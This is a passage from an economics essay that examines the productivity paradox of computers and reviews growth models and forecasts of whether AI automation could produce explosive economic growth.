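| 1974–1994 | 1.6% | 44 years |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 years |
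| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 years |

The burst of growth that began in 1995 left output per hour about 12 per cent higher in 2004 than it would have been at the earlier rate. This was a substantial gain in the level of output per hour, but the growth rate then fell below its pre-1995 rate. An explanation therefore has to cover both why computers had so little visible effect before 1995 and why the faster growth did not last.

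### A small share of costs

The simplest explanation is that computers were a small share of costs. Under the cost-share rule, an input adds to growth roughly its share of costs times its own growth rate. Oliner and Sichel applied this rule to computer hardware in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). In 1985 computers made up only 1.8 per cent of the value of American business equipment and buildings. Because computers became obsolete so fast, each dollar invested in them had to earn about 37 cents a year, compared with 15 cents for other equipment and buildings. Even so, they earned only 0.9 per cent of business income between 1980 and 1992.

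The stock of computers grew by about 27 per cent a year over that period. Multiplying the two figures gives a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year, and Oliner and Sichel's more exact calculation gives 0.21. Productivity growth had slowed by about one and a half percentage points in the early 1970s, so computers could not have come close to offsetting the slowdown. Oliner and Sichel replied to Solow that computers were not everywhere, at least by the measure that matters for growth.

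Much of that small contribution went to replacing obsolete machines. Oliner and Sichel imagine a machine that produces $6 trillion of output a year, enough to double the American economy of the time, but wears out within the year and costs $6 trillion to replace. GDP would double, but people could consume no more than before. After subtracting the value that computers lost each year, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution to growth at 0.07 percentage points.

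The calculation assumes that a dollar invested in computers earned no more, after allowing for obsolescence, than a dollar invested in anything else. A study of 367 large firms had found much higher returns, about 81 per cent a year before allowing for obsolescence, and using that figure raises the contribution to 0.35 points. Adding software and the staff who ran the machines to the original calculation raises it to 0.40 points, and neither change alters the conclusion.

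Quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 15 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s. According to Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, they fell by 28 per cent a year between 1995 and 1998, and firms bought far more computers. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, repeated their earlier exercise with these results.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
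|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware's share of business income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of hardware per year | 31% | 18% | 36% |
| Hardware's contribution to output growth (points a year) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| The same for hardware, software and communications equipment | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

(The hardware growth rates are logarithmic, which is the form the rule needs. In ordinary terms, 36 per cent is about 43 per cent.)

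Computer production also raised growth because manufacturers were getting far more computing power from the same labour and materials, a gain in total factor productivity. Oliner and Sichel attribute about two-thirds of the late-1990s acceleration in output per hour to the use and production of computing equipment. Jorgenson and Stiroh find a smaller contribution from hardware, 0.46 percentage points a year, partly because they measure a broader economy that includes the services of housing and household goods.

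The Internet itself had added little to growth by the end of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10 per cent of the cost. That gave a saving of $15 billion, or 0.2 per cent of business output. Spread over four years, this adds well under 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Coyle's figure of one point for broadband therefore looks too high for the 1990s. It is close to the total contribution of all computing and communications equipment, and about half of that contribution predated the boom.

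The cost-share rule also implies that such a burst can end quickly. Hardware adds 0.6 points a year only while the stock keeps growing by 36 per cent a year, which requires prices to keep falling fast and firms to keep buying. Jorgenson and Stiroh warned in 2000 that nobody could guarantee this. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2013 that the use and production of information technology added about 1.5 points a year to growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2004, but only about 0.6 points between 2004 and 2012. On these figures, the end of the computing boom accounts for more than half of the American slowdown after 2004.

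However, growth accounting cannot explain why firms found so few profitable uses for computers despite their low price. It takes computers' share of income as given, and a technology that transformed every workplace would presumably have earned a larger share.

### Electric motors and the long wait for results

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David suggested that computers were following the same path as electricity. Thomas Edison patented a light bulb in 1880, but by 1900 only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!).

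A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to be arranged around the shafts. The first manufacturers to try electricity mostly kept this arrangement and used motors to turn sections of the old shafting. They saved some fuel but worked much as before.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999) describe the consequences in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order the work was done. Materials moved through the plant faster, and engineers could alter one department without stopping the others.

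All this required a new factory, and firms had little reason to abandon old ones that still worked. Electricity from central power stations also became cheap only after about 1914. Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

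David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of cheap electric power, high wages and heavy investment in new plants. War and then legislation cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose, relative to other prices, to 50 to 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier. Firms became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer, which suited the new factories.

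The American productivity revival began five years after David published the comparison. *Productivity Growth and Capital Deepening in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Fleming, 2021) puts the delay before productivity gains at about 40 years for electricity and about 25 for the microprocessor, which dates from 1971. This timing gives David's theory some support.

Triplett doubted that computers and electricity were alike. The price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in its first 45 years, while electricity prices only began to fall in their fourth decade. A mill beside a river could keep its water wheel for years because water power remained cheaper than electricity, but nobody kept a mechanical calculator for long. Computers therefore took over existing work first. He also argued that firms computerize their most valuable tasks first, so each later application tends to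 be worth less. If so, there would be no delayed surge. David later defended the comparison with further evidence and argued that delay was compatible with other explanations of the paradox.

The record since then supports each of them in part. Productivity growth did surge, which Triplett's argument gave little reason to expect. But the surge lasted about a decade, whereas growth in American output per hour stayed high for half a century after 1920, with electricity as one of several causes. A supporter of David can reply that the main reorganization around computers is still to come, but disappointing data cannot refute that prediction unless it includes a date.

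### Investment that the statistics miss

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, make the idea of delay measurable. A firm that buys computers also has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures and organize its data. This work produces a valuable asset that national accounts mostly leave out.

A firm with 100 employees might produce 100 units a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures, output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The next year the ten return to ordinary work, and all 100 employees use the new procedures to produce 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28 per cent, although the firm is only 15 per cent more productive than at the start. On a chart, the dip and climb look like a letter J.

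Unrecorded investment of this kind would also help explain the very high returns that firms seemed to earn on computers. If a company spends a dollar on hardware and several more on reorganization, and a researcher counts only the hardware, the hardware will look far more profitable than it is. A less encouraging explanation is that some uses of computers, such as faster share trading, may enrich one firm at another's expense and add nothing to total output, as Triplett points out.

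When Brynjolfsson and colleagues include the missing investment in software and hardware, their estimates of American total factor productivity are 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap means that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 points a year after 2004. The correction also raises growth before 2004, so it explains less than 0.3 points of the 1.5-point fall in the growth of output per hour between the two periods.

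The J-curve is therefore a good reason to distrust productivity figures while firms are installing a new technology. But it does little to explain why growth stayed slow after 2004, and even less to explain why computers have not produced a second surge.

Michael Kiley, then at the Federal Reserve, made a more extreme estimate that computer hardware had reduced growth by 0.27 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1998, because the disruption from installing new machines outweighed the output of those already installed. He expected the contribution to turn positive when the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley's estimate exaggerated the temporary costs, since even a mature computer system needs constant support.

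### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Computers may have raised growth without the statistics recording it. In 1994 the economist Zvi Griliches observed that more than 70 per cent of private computer investment had gone into trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hardest to measure. Cash machines show the difficulty. According to research that Triplett describes, a withdrawal from a machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a human teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals for the same amount of business. The bank therefore saved little, while customers gained convenience for which most paid nothing extra.

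If errors like this hid one percentage point of growth every year, true growth in output per hour would have been 3.7 per cent before 1973 and 2.6 per cent afterwards, and the drop would be just as large. Worsening errors could explain part of the drop, but Triplett points out that services were becoming more important only gradually, while growth fell abruptly.

The argument returned after 2004, when people began to spend hours a day on free online services. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published surveys that asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up such a service for a year. The typical answer was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for online maps.

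Syverson estimates that if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015, or $9,200 per person. Chicago Booth's *Has American Productivity Really Slowed* puts the shortfall at 15 per cent of output. Estimates of what online services are worth to their users, though large, cannot be compared directly with this shortfall, because GDP counts what people pay, not the most they would pay or the least they would accept to do without. Earlier growth figures also left out much of the benefit of clean water and antibiotics. Search engines and email were already common in 2004, so much of their value arrived before the slowdown.

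Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018) reports several other checks by Syverson. By then the missing output had reached about $4 trillion, but the highest estimate Syverson had found for the uncounted value of digital goods was about $900 billion. The industries that make those goods had grown by $750 billion since the mid-2000s, after inflation. For uncounted growth in those industries to explain the missing output, statisticians would have to have missed more than five times as much growth as they recorded.

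The slowdown was also international. Syverson (2022), in a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, found that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In the countries with data, the size of the fall was unrelated to the importance of digital goods in the economy. This is some evidence against attributing the slowdown entirely to the end of the computing boom.

David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by correcting the American figures directly. Statisticians had underestimated the improvement in computer hardware, but American factories produced much more of that hardware before 2004 than afterwards. The corrections therefore raised measured growth more in the earlier period, which made the slowdown in output per hour slightly worse. Byrne and colleagues also argued that much of the benefit of smartphones comes in people's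 free time, where it can make life better without making any business more productive.

Digital services have probably improved people's lives by more than GDP shows, but this mismeasurement does not explain the missing growth. It is too small, its timing does not fit, and it does not match the differences between countries.

### Where computers were useful and where people spent money

Another explanation, from Gordon, is that computers changed a narrower part of life than earlier inventions did. He argues that innovation since 1970 has mostly concerned entertainment, communication and information processing. People still eat, dress, travel and heat their homes much as their parents did, and medicine has advanced more slowly than before.

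The spread of productivity gains across industries fits this view. When factories adopted electric motors, 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries had faster productivity growth in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David and Wright contrast this broad pattern with the 1970s and 1980s, when gains appeared in scattered industries. Jorgenson and Stiroh traced much of the late-1990s improvement in total factor productivity to the firms that made computers and chips. Finance and other services, which used computers most intensively, continued to lag.

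Gordon initially went further, arguing in 1999 that computer manufacturing accounted for the whole rise in the productivity trend once temporary effects of the boom were removed. Revised data weakened that claim. In Gordon's updated figures, the trend had risen by about 0.5 points, of which computer manufacturing explained 0.3. Oliner and Sichel also found that faster total factor productivity growth outside computers and chips contributed about 0.3 points to the acceleration. Computing reached other industries in the late 1990s but transformed few of them.

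Computers also gave people a misleading sense of how fast things were changing. Triplett notes that the average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. More products were added in the second period than in the first, but the growth rate fell from about 6 per cent a year to about 3.5. An economy growing at a constant rate needs more new things each year than the year before, so a record number of inventions is not evidence of faster growth.

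Growth also depends on what people buy with their gains. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose productivity grows by 4 per cent a year, and half on services whose productivity grows by 1 per cent. Average growth is 2.5 per cent. If services come to take 80 per cent of spending, the average falls to 1.6 per cent, even though neither industry has slowed. The economist William Baumol described this process in the 1960s. People want only so much of the goods that become cheaper, so they spend the savings on services such as health care and education, where productivity grows more slowly.

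Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, gives an example of how a successful technology can make up only a small share of the economy. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of British GDP.

This shift is a steady drag on growth, but it does not explain either abrupt slowdown. More than half of American workers were already outside farming, mining, construction and manufacturing in 1940, and growth was fast for another 30 years. The shift also fits computing in the 1990s poorly. Hardware's share of income rose while its price collapsed, because firms kept finding more uses for it. But the share was still under 2 per cent at the height of the boom, so most of the economy's costs lay elsewhere.

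### What growth would have been without computers

Although computers did not raise growth above its old rate, they may have stopped it from falling further. Oliner and Sichel estimate that between 1974 and 1990 the use of computing equipment added 0.45 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, and improvements in making computers and their chips added 0.17. Together these made up more than 40 per cent of the total. By a rough calculation, growth without them would have been about 0.8 per cent a year instead of 1.4.

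Computers probably raised growth, but by less than growth accounting implies. Without them, firms would have bought more of other machinery, as Oliner and Sichel acknowledge, and engineers would have worked on other problems. Other capital contributed less to growth in the 1980s than in the 1970s, while computers contributed more, which suggests that computers partly replaced other capital.

This explanation fits well with the evidence that ideas have become harder to find. Computing may have kept growth going after the gains from electric factories and motorways faded. But the explanation is hard to test, because nobody can observe what those engineers would have invented instead.

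### Why people remained the limit

Even when computing became very cheap, people still had to do most of the work. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) says that computers automated calculation and access to knowledge. Those are parts of many jobs but seldom the whole of one. If a report takes eight hours, including two spent typing and looking things up, a computer that does those two hours' work instantly raises output per hour by a third, but making the computer faster would not raise it further.

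Triplett recalled having to wait for the university's computer as a graduate student, when computer time was worth more than a student's time. By 1998 the computer on Triplett's desk was idle most of the time, waiting for input. The obvious ways to get more from such a machine were to have more people use it or to find a way for it to work without them.

Oliner and Sichel's growth rates imply that the stock of computing equipment in American business grew roughly 400-fold between 1970 and 1992, while hours worked rose by about a third. Labour still earned about 70 per cent of business income. Firms could order as many computers as they liked, but they still needed people to decide what each one should do and to act on the results.

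In research, too, people still had to choose the problems, devise the experiments and interpret the findings. Computers let scientists analyse in minutes what had once taken months, and engineers could not have designed modern chips without them. But a laboratory that doubled its computers gave each researcher more computing power without adding researchers.

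## What a technology must do to raise the growth rate

Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase its stock by investing output in it. Machines and buildings are accumulable, since firms can buy more computers and computer makers can build more factories. Labour was in effect accumulable in the Malthusian economy, because people had larger families when they became richer. They no longer do, so labour is now the most important input that investment cannot increase.

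Investment in machines adds less and less to output if the number of workers stays fixed. With capital's share of income at one third, an economy that doubles its machines but not its workers produces only 26 per cent more, yet has twice as many machines to maintain. If it could double its workers as well, output would double, and so would the amount available to invest. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models that economists have built on this idea and conclude that the central question is whether machines can become close enough substitutes for labour to drive growth on their own. Machines could substitute for labour in production, in research or in both, and the conditions for faster growth differ in each case.

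### Machines in place of workers

Suppose machines can do every job, including building more machines. An economy with twice as many machines then produces twice as much, so output is proportional to capital. People save part of the output and turn it into new machines, while some of the old ones wear out. Therefore:

Growth rate = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

If an economy saves 25 per cent of its output, produces output worth one third of its capital each year, and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, new machines add 8.3 per cent to its capital stock and it grows by about 3.3 per cent a year. Gross world product grew faster than that between 2000 and 2019. With the same rate of wear, an economy that saves 50 per cent of its output and produces output equal to its capital stock each year grows by 50 − 5, or 45, per cent a year.

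Machines do all the work in both economies, so full automation alone is not enough for explosive growth. If the first economy doubled its saving and changed nothing else, it would grow by 11.7 per cent a year. If it instead tripled its output per unit of capital, it would grow by 20 per cent a year.

Trammell and Korinek describe output per unit of capital as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. That number depends on the cost of a machine that can replace a worker. Firms would start buying such machines long before they were cheap enough to speed up growth. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, or $424,000 per worker. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if capital's share is one third, a robot that can do any job is worth buying once it costs less than twice that amount, or roughly $850,000.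 At that price, an extra dollar of capital would produce only 14 cents a year, given American output of about $29 trillion. Saving a quarter of that would add 3.5 cents, less than the 5 cents lost to depreciation each year, so growth would still depend on better technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy could grow by 30 per cent a year without any technological progress if artificial workers cost about $15,000 each and society saved a fifth of its output. That is also their rough estimate of the cost of computing hardware that matches a human brain. At $50,000 each, society would have to save 46 per cent of its output for the same growth.

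The $15,000 does not include a body for physical work. The calculation also treats depreciation as negligible, although computers become obsolete quickly. If the artificial workers lost 30 per cent of their value each year and other capital lost 5 per cent, the required saving rate in the same model would rise from 20 per cent to about 34 per cent.

Automation could change how much an economy saves by shifting income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share of it. If workers save 10 per cent of their income, owners save 40 per cent and workers receive two thirds of all income, the economy saves 20 per cent. If all income went to owners, it would save 40 per cent. However, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that workers' savings pay for some of the investment in automation. If wages fall before the owners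 of machines earn enough to make up the difference, automation can reduce the savings that fund it. They define "breakaway" as the point at which income from machines alone can pay for further automation.

Machines might raise the growth rate without replacing people everywhere. If machines can build machines but consumer goods still need workers, capital can grow at 45 per cent a year. With capital's share at one third in consumer goods, consumption would then grow at about 15 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case, because it requires capital's share to stay constant while machines become far more plentiful. If workers were harder to replace than this assumes, consumption would grow no faster than workers' productivity.

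### When the machines keep improving

In the examples so far, each machine produces the same amount every year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) adds steady technological progress to a fully automated economy. Output per unit of capital then rises over time, so the growth rate rises too. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, growth in the first economy rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 12.7 per cent after 70 years and 29 per cent after 140.

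Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth in this model, but ordinary progress could take more than a century to get there. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect faster progress. When labour is scarce, inventors benefit most from making workers more productive, but once machines can do everything, they benefit most from improving the machines.

Machines could also improve as a by-product of being used. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, which makes further automation possible. Output can then become infinite in a finite time, even though data has diminishing returns. This happens only if capital also accumulates, because long-run growth stops if the stock of machines is fixed.

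Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, reaches a more moderate result by separating physical action from the information that guides it. Software can improve the instructions indefinitely, but thermodynamics limits how much physical work a machine can get from a given amount of energy. Output per unit of capital therefore has a ceiling, and full automation leads to a constant growth rate. That rate could still be very high, because it follows the same formula as before, with output per unit of capital at its maximum.

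### Automating part of the work

In a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues take as their starting point, even partial automation raises long-run growth. Higher productivity leads firms to install more capital, and this adds more to growth when a larger share of production depends on machines:

Growth of output per worker = productivity growth ÷ (1 − machines' share of production)

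With productivity growing by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives these long-run rates.

| Machines' share of production | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5% |
| One half | 2% |
| Two thirds | 3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

Trammell and Korinek use the last row for an economy in which machines do all the work but land and natural resources still account for 5 per cent of production. But growth could take a very long time to reach the rate in that row. If such an economy started with the same saving, depreciation and output per unit of capital as the 3.3 per cent example, it would grow by about 4 per cent a year at first and 11 per cent a year after a century.

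Zeira's model also implies that growth rose steadily over two centuries of automation, but in the frontier economy it did not. Aghion and colleagues explain the lack of a steady rise by assuming that tasks complement one another, so that the slowest ones limit output. In an extreme version, 100 people are divided equally among 100 tasks, and every product needs all 100 tasks in fixed proportions. If machines take over 50 tasks, two people can work on each of the others, and output can double. To double it again, machines have to take over half of the remaining 50.

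If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, and there are always enough machines, output grows by about 2 per cent a year. Growth is still about 2 per cent after 350 years, when people do fewer than one in a thousand of the original tasks. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues with less rigid tasks, growth also settles at 2 per cent. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

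Steady automation may therefore have helped to produce the familiar growth trend instead of breaking it. In the simple example, if machines took over 3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, growth would rise to about 3 per cent and stay there only while that pace continued. If automation went fast enough, the economy could no longer build enough machines to do all the tasks that machines could do. Capital would then be scarcer than labour, and output would be proportional to capital, as it is under full automation.

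Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the steady result is a special case. It requires automation to be the only kind of technological progress, but tractors and computers also get better at tasks they already do. When the researchers add such improvements, either growth or capital's share of income usually rises over time.

People also invent new tasks, such as web design, so machines that could do all of today's jobs might still leave plenty of work for people. Trammell and Korinek accept this but argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too.

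### Technology that enlarges research

So far, research effort has grown mainly because more people moved into research. If machines could do the research, effort could instead grow with technology itself, since better technology raises output and some of that output can buy more machines for research. Trammell and Korinek's version of the idea-production function is then roughly:

Growth rate of technology = constant × technology^(λ − β)

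Here β is again how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort produces ideas twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the same condition in terms of doublings. Progress accelerates when each doubling of research effort more than doubles what the research improves, because that gain is more than enough to double the effort again.

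The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, λ is 1, and technology starts at a level of 1 and initially grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Years | Technology, β = 0.5 | Growth per year | Technology, β = 3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.3% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 1.7 | 0.33% |
| 150 | 16 | 4% | 2.0 | 0.25% |
| 190 | 400 | 20% | 2.2 | 0.21% |

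When β is 0.5, each doubling of technology takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before, and technology in the equation becomes infinite after 200 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, such as one caused by full automation of production with steady progress, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date.

When β is 3, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research effort. After a century, technology is 1.7 times its initial level, compared with 1.6 times if research effort had stayed constant. Even if the machines added a great deal of research effort at once, they would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

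The evidence for the economy as a whole suggests that the effect would fade. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that λ is only about a third of β. Research by Ekerdt and Wu, which Trammell and Korinek cite, suggests that this ratio is too low for machines. As more people became researchers, their average ability fell, whereas anyone could run many copies of the best machine. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about three fifths, which is still below one. For computer chips the ratio is around five, so the outcome depends heavily on which technologies the machines would be improving.

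These estimates give only the ratio, so growth may instead have stayed constant because extra researchers add almost nothing, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. In that case, β could be close to zero, and machines could raise growth only to some fixed maximum.

Automating research can raise long-run growth without causing a growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if λ is a third of β, full automation of research raises long-run growth from a third to a half of the rate of population growth. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, long-run growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

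Aghion and colleagues get a similar result when automation is continuous but never complete. As machines take over research tasks, a constant number of scientists can concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain. If this makes effective research effort grow by 3 per cent a year, and β is 3, technology grows by 1 per cent a year without any new scientists. A single round of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. This may be one reason why computers, which took over much of the calculation in science, did not permanently raise growth.

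They also show that fully automating research can lead to infinite output in finite time, but this example requires β to be less than 1. A machine might understand far more existing knowledge than any scientist, which could make new ideas easier to find. But if ideas have become harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, better researchers wouldn't change which ideas are left to find.

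### Automating production and research together

The two kinds of automation reinforce each other. Better technology raises output directly, and if machines do much of the work in production, it also leads to a large increase in capital. Research then has more machines to use. In a model with fully automated research, Trammell and Korinek's condition for accelerating growth becomes:

λ ÷ (1 − machines' share of production) > β

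With λ at 1 and β at 3, machines need to account for more than two thirds of production for growth to accelerate. At their present share of about one third, the left-hand side is 1.5, so growth fades. At 80 per cent it is 5, so growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu get a threshold of 68 per cent from the measured ratio of λ to β.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for explosive growth, because it holds even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. Its weak point is the assumption that machines keep their share of production as their work becomes cheap. If the tasks people still do are essential and hard to replace, spending will shift toward those tasks, as Baumol described, and the machines' share will fall. In that case, machines would have to do all or very nearly all tasks before growth took off.

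### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If machines were becoming substitutes for labour across the economy, several statistics should start to change. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposes six tests for a "singularity", a point after which improvements in information technology make growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists them. The reasons in the second column follow from the models above.

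| Test | Why it might signal a singularity |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above one) | Scarce labour no longer limits output |
| Productivity growth is rising | Output is accelerating relative to the people producing it |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Income moves from workers to the owners of machines |
| Capital is rising relative to output, at an increasing rate | Machines are accumulating quickly |
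| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Investment is moving towards machines that can replace mental work |
| Official statistics are missing more and more productivity growth | The acceleration may have begun without appearing in the data |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. According to Trammell and Korinek, he found that machines and labour were still complements and that growth was not rising. Capital's share of income had risen modestly, but there were other explanations for that.

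The test based on capital relative to output could give the wrong result. Capital equals one year's output in the economy that grows by 45 per cent a year, but three years' output in the one that grows by 3.3 per cent. An economy that moved from the slower rate to the faster would therefore have less capital relative to output, even as its total stock of machines grew rapidly. The Stanford researchers leave this test off their list for a similar reason.

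Nordhaus's tests would also give little warning if automation began in research. A few firms could automate their laboratories while nearly everyone else worked as before, with little change in wages, investment or productivity in the wider economy. Trammell and Korinek argue that a lack of visible effects therefore cannot rule out a sudden acceleration. But this makes the theory hard to test with national statistics, so evidence for it would have to come from research itself.

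### A checklist for new technologies

Growiec suggests judging a technology by whether production could continue without people, whether it makes further innovation easier, and whether it slows the loss of old knowledge. The first two questions matter most today. Adding the conditions for faster growth gives a short checklist:

1. Does the technology make some activity cheaper or better without changing how fast later improvements arrive? If so, expect a level effect, even if it takes decades to spread.
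2. Does it make research effort grow faster every year, slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find, or let machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year? If so, growth can rise by a modest amount and stay higher for as long as this continues.
3. Can investment enlarge everything that production needs, including a substitute for human work? If so, multiply the saving rate by output per unit of capital and subtract depreciation. With 25 per cent saving and 5 per cent depreciation, growth of 30 per cent a year requires annual output worth 1.4 times the capital stock.
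4. Does better technology automatically enlarge research effort, with returns high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas? If so, growth accelerates, and it can become explosive if nothing else limits it first.

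## AI that does research and other mental work

AI is the leading candidate for a new growth break because, unlike ordinary computers, it could let investment increase the supply of mental work, including research. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run more copies by buying more computers. Those copies can do research, including on how to build a better model.

### Davidson's report and Jones's review

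Davidson wrote the 2021 report partly to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 at about 80 per cent, and defined it as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. If there were strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3 per cent a year until 2100, that forecast had to be wrong.

Davidson found no such reasons, and offered three arguments that growth might explode. First, higher output used to support more people, who produced more inventions, until falling birth rates broke that link. AI could restore it if higher output paid for more AI systems. Second, models that economists built to explain steady modern growth also tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Third, the growth rate has risen a great deal before, and Davidson thought 120 years of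 steady growth were too few to rule out another rise.

In the best survey of economists that Davidson could find, however, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. Davidson gave this limited weight because the survey showed the experts only 20th-century growth rates and included no questions about advanced AI or unlikely outcomes.

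The report concludes that explosive growth is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that Davidson gave a probability of more than 30 per cent to human-level AI arriving early enough to cause such growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at about 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a one in ten chance of explosive growth by 2100.

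The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, thought even this too high. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he called growth of 30 per cent a year "very unlikely". Growth at that rate would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years, whereas all of history has raised American incomes to about 100 times the starvation level. Firms would have to replace most of their equipment within a few years, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would try to stop them.

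Benjamin Jones also doubts that automating a task always gives people more of what they want from it. A self-driving car replaces the driver but doesn't get the passenger there sooner, and adding more cars causes congestion. Much faster travel would require new inventions, and inventors need experiments. If testing an AI's theories required a bigger particle collider, building one would take years.

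Davidson replied that people before the Industrial Revolution could have dismissed modern growth on similar grounds, and argued that incomes could rise a hundredfold without much new infrastructure. World output is about $10,000 per person, while some people already consume more than $1 million a year. If everyone reached that level in 18 years, growth would average 30 per cent a year. AI could also give everyone expert medical care, teaching and legal advice, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs.

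The argument about rich people's consumption is weak. People who spend $1 million a year spend a lot of it on large houses, good locations and other people's time, and just building such houses for 8 billion people would be an enormous project. Expert advice is a better example, since copying software costs little. But people can use only so much advice, and Davidson accepts that its share of the economy would shrink as it became plentiful. The result could be a very large rise in the level of output, rather than in its long-run growth rate.

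### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments again in 2023 and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", roughly five times Davidson's figure. They found that standard growth models predict explosive growth under a wide range of assumptions, as long as AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Even a temporary burst of automation could be enough, since raising output tenfold in eight years would mean average growth of 33 per cent a year.

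"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine counterarguments and criticizes many of them for lacking numbers. For instance, even if land or energy will eventually limit output, the economy might grow a hundredfold before it reaches that limit. The paper takes regulation more seriously, but argues that it would have to be worldwide and long-lasting to prevent explosive growth.

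The agreement among growth models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume AI can replace people, which is much of what the sceptics doubt. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that they are applying these models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Their estimate of even odds is a considered judgement, and the models alone could not produce it.

### What AI can do in research now

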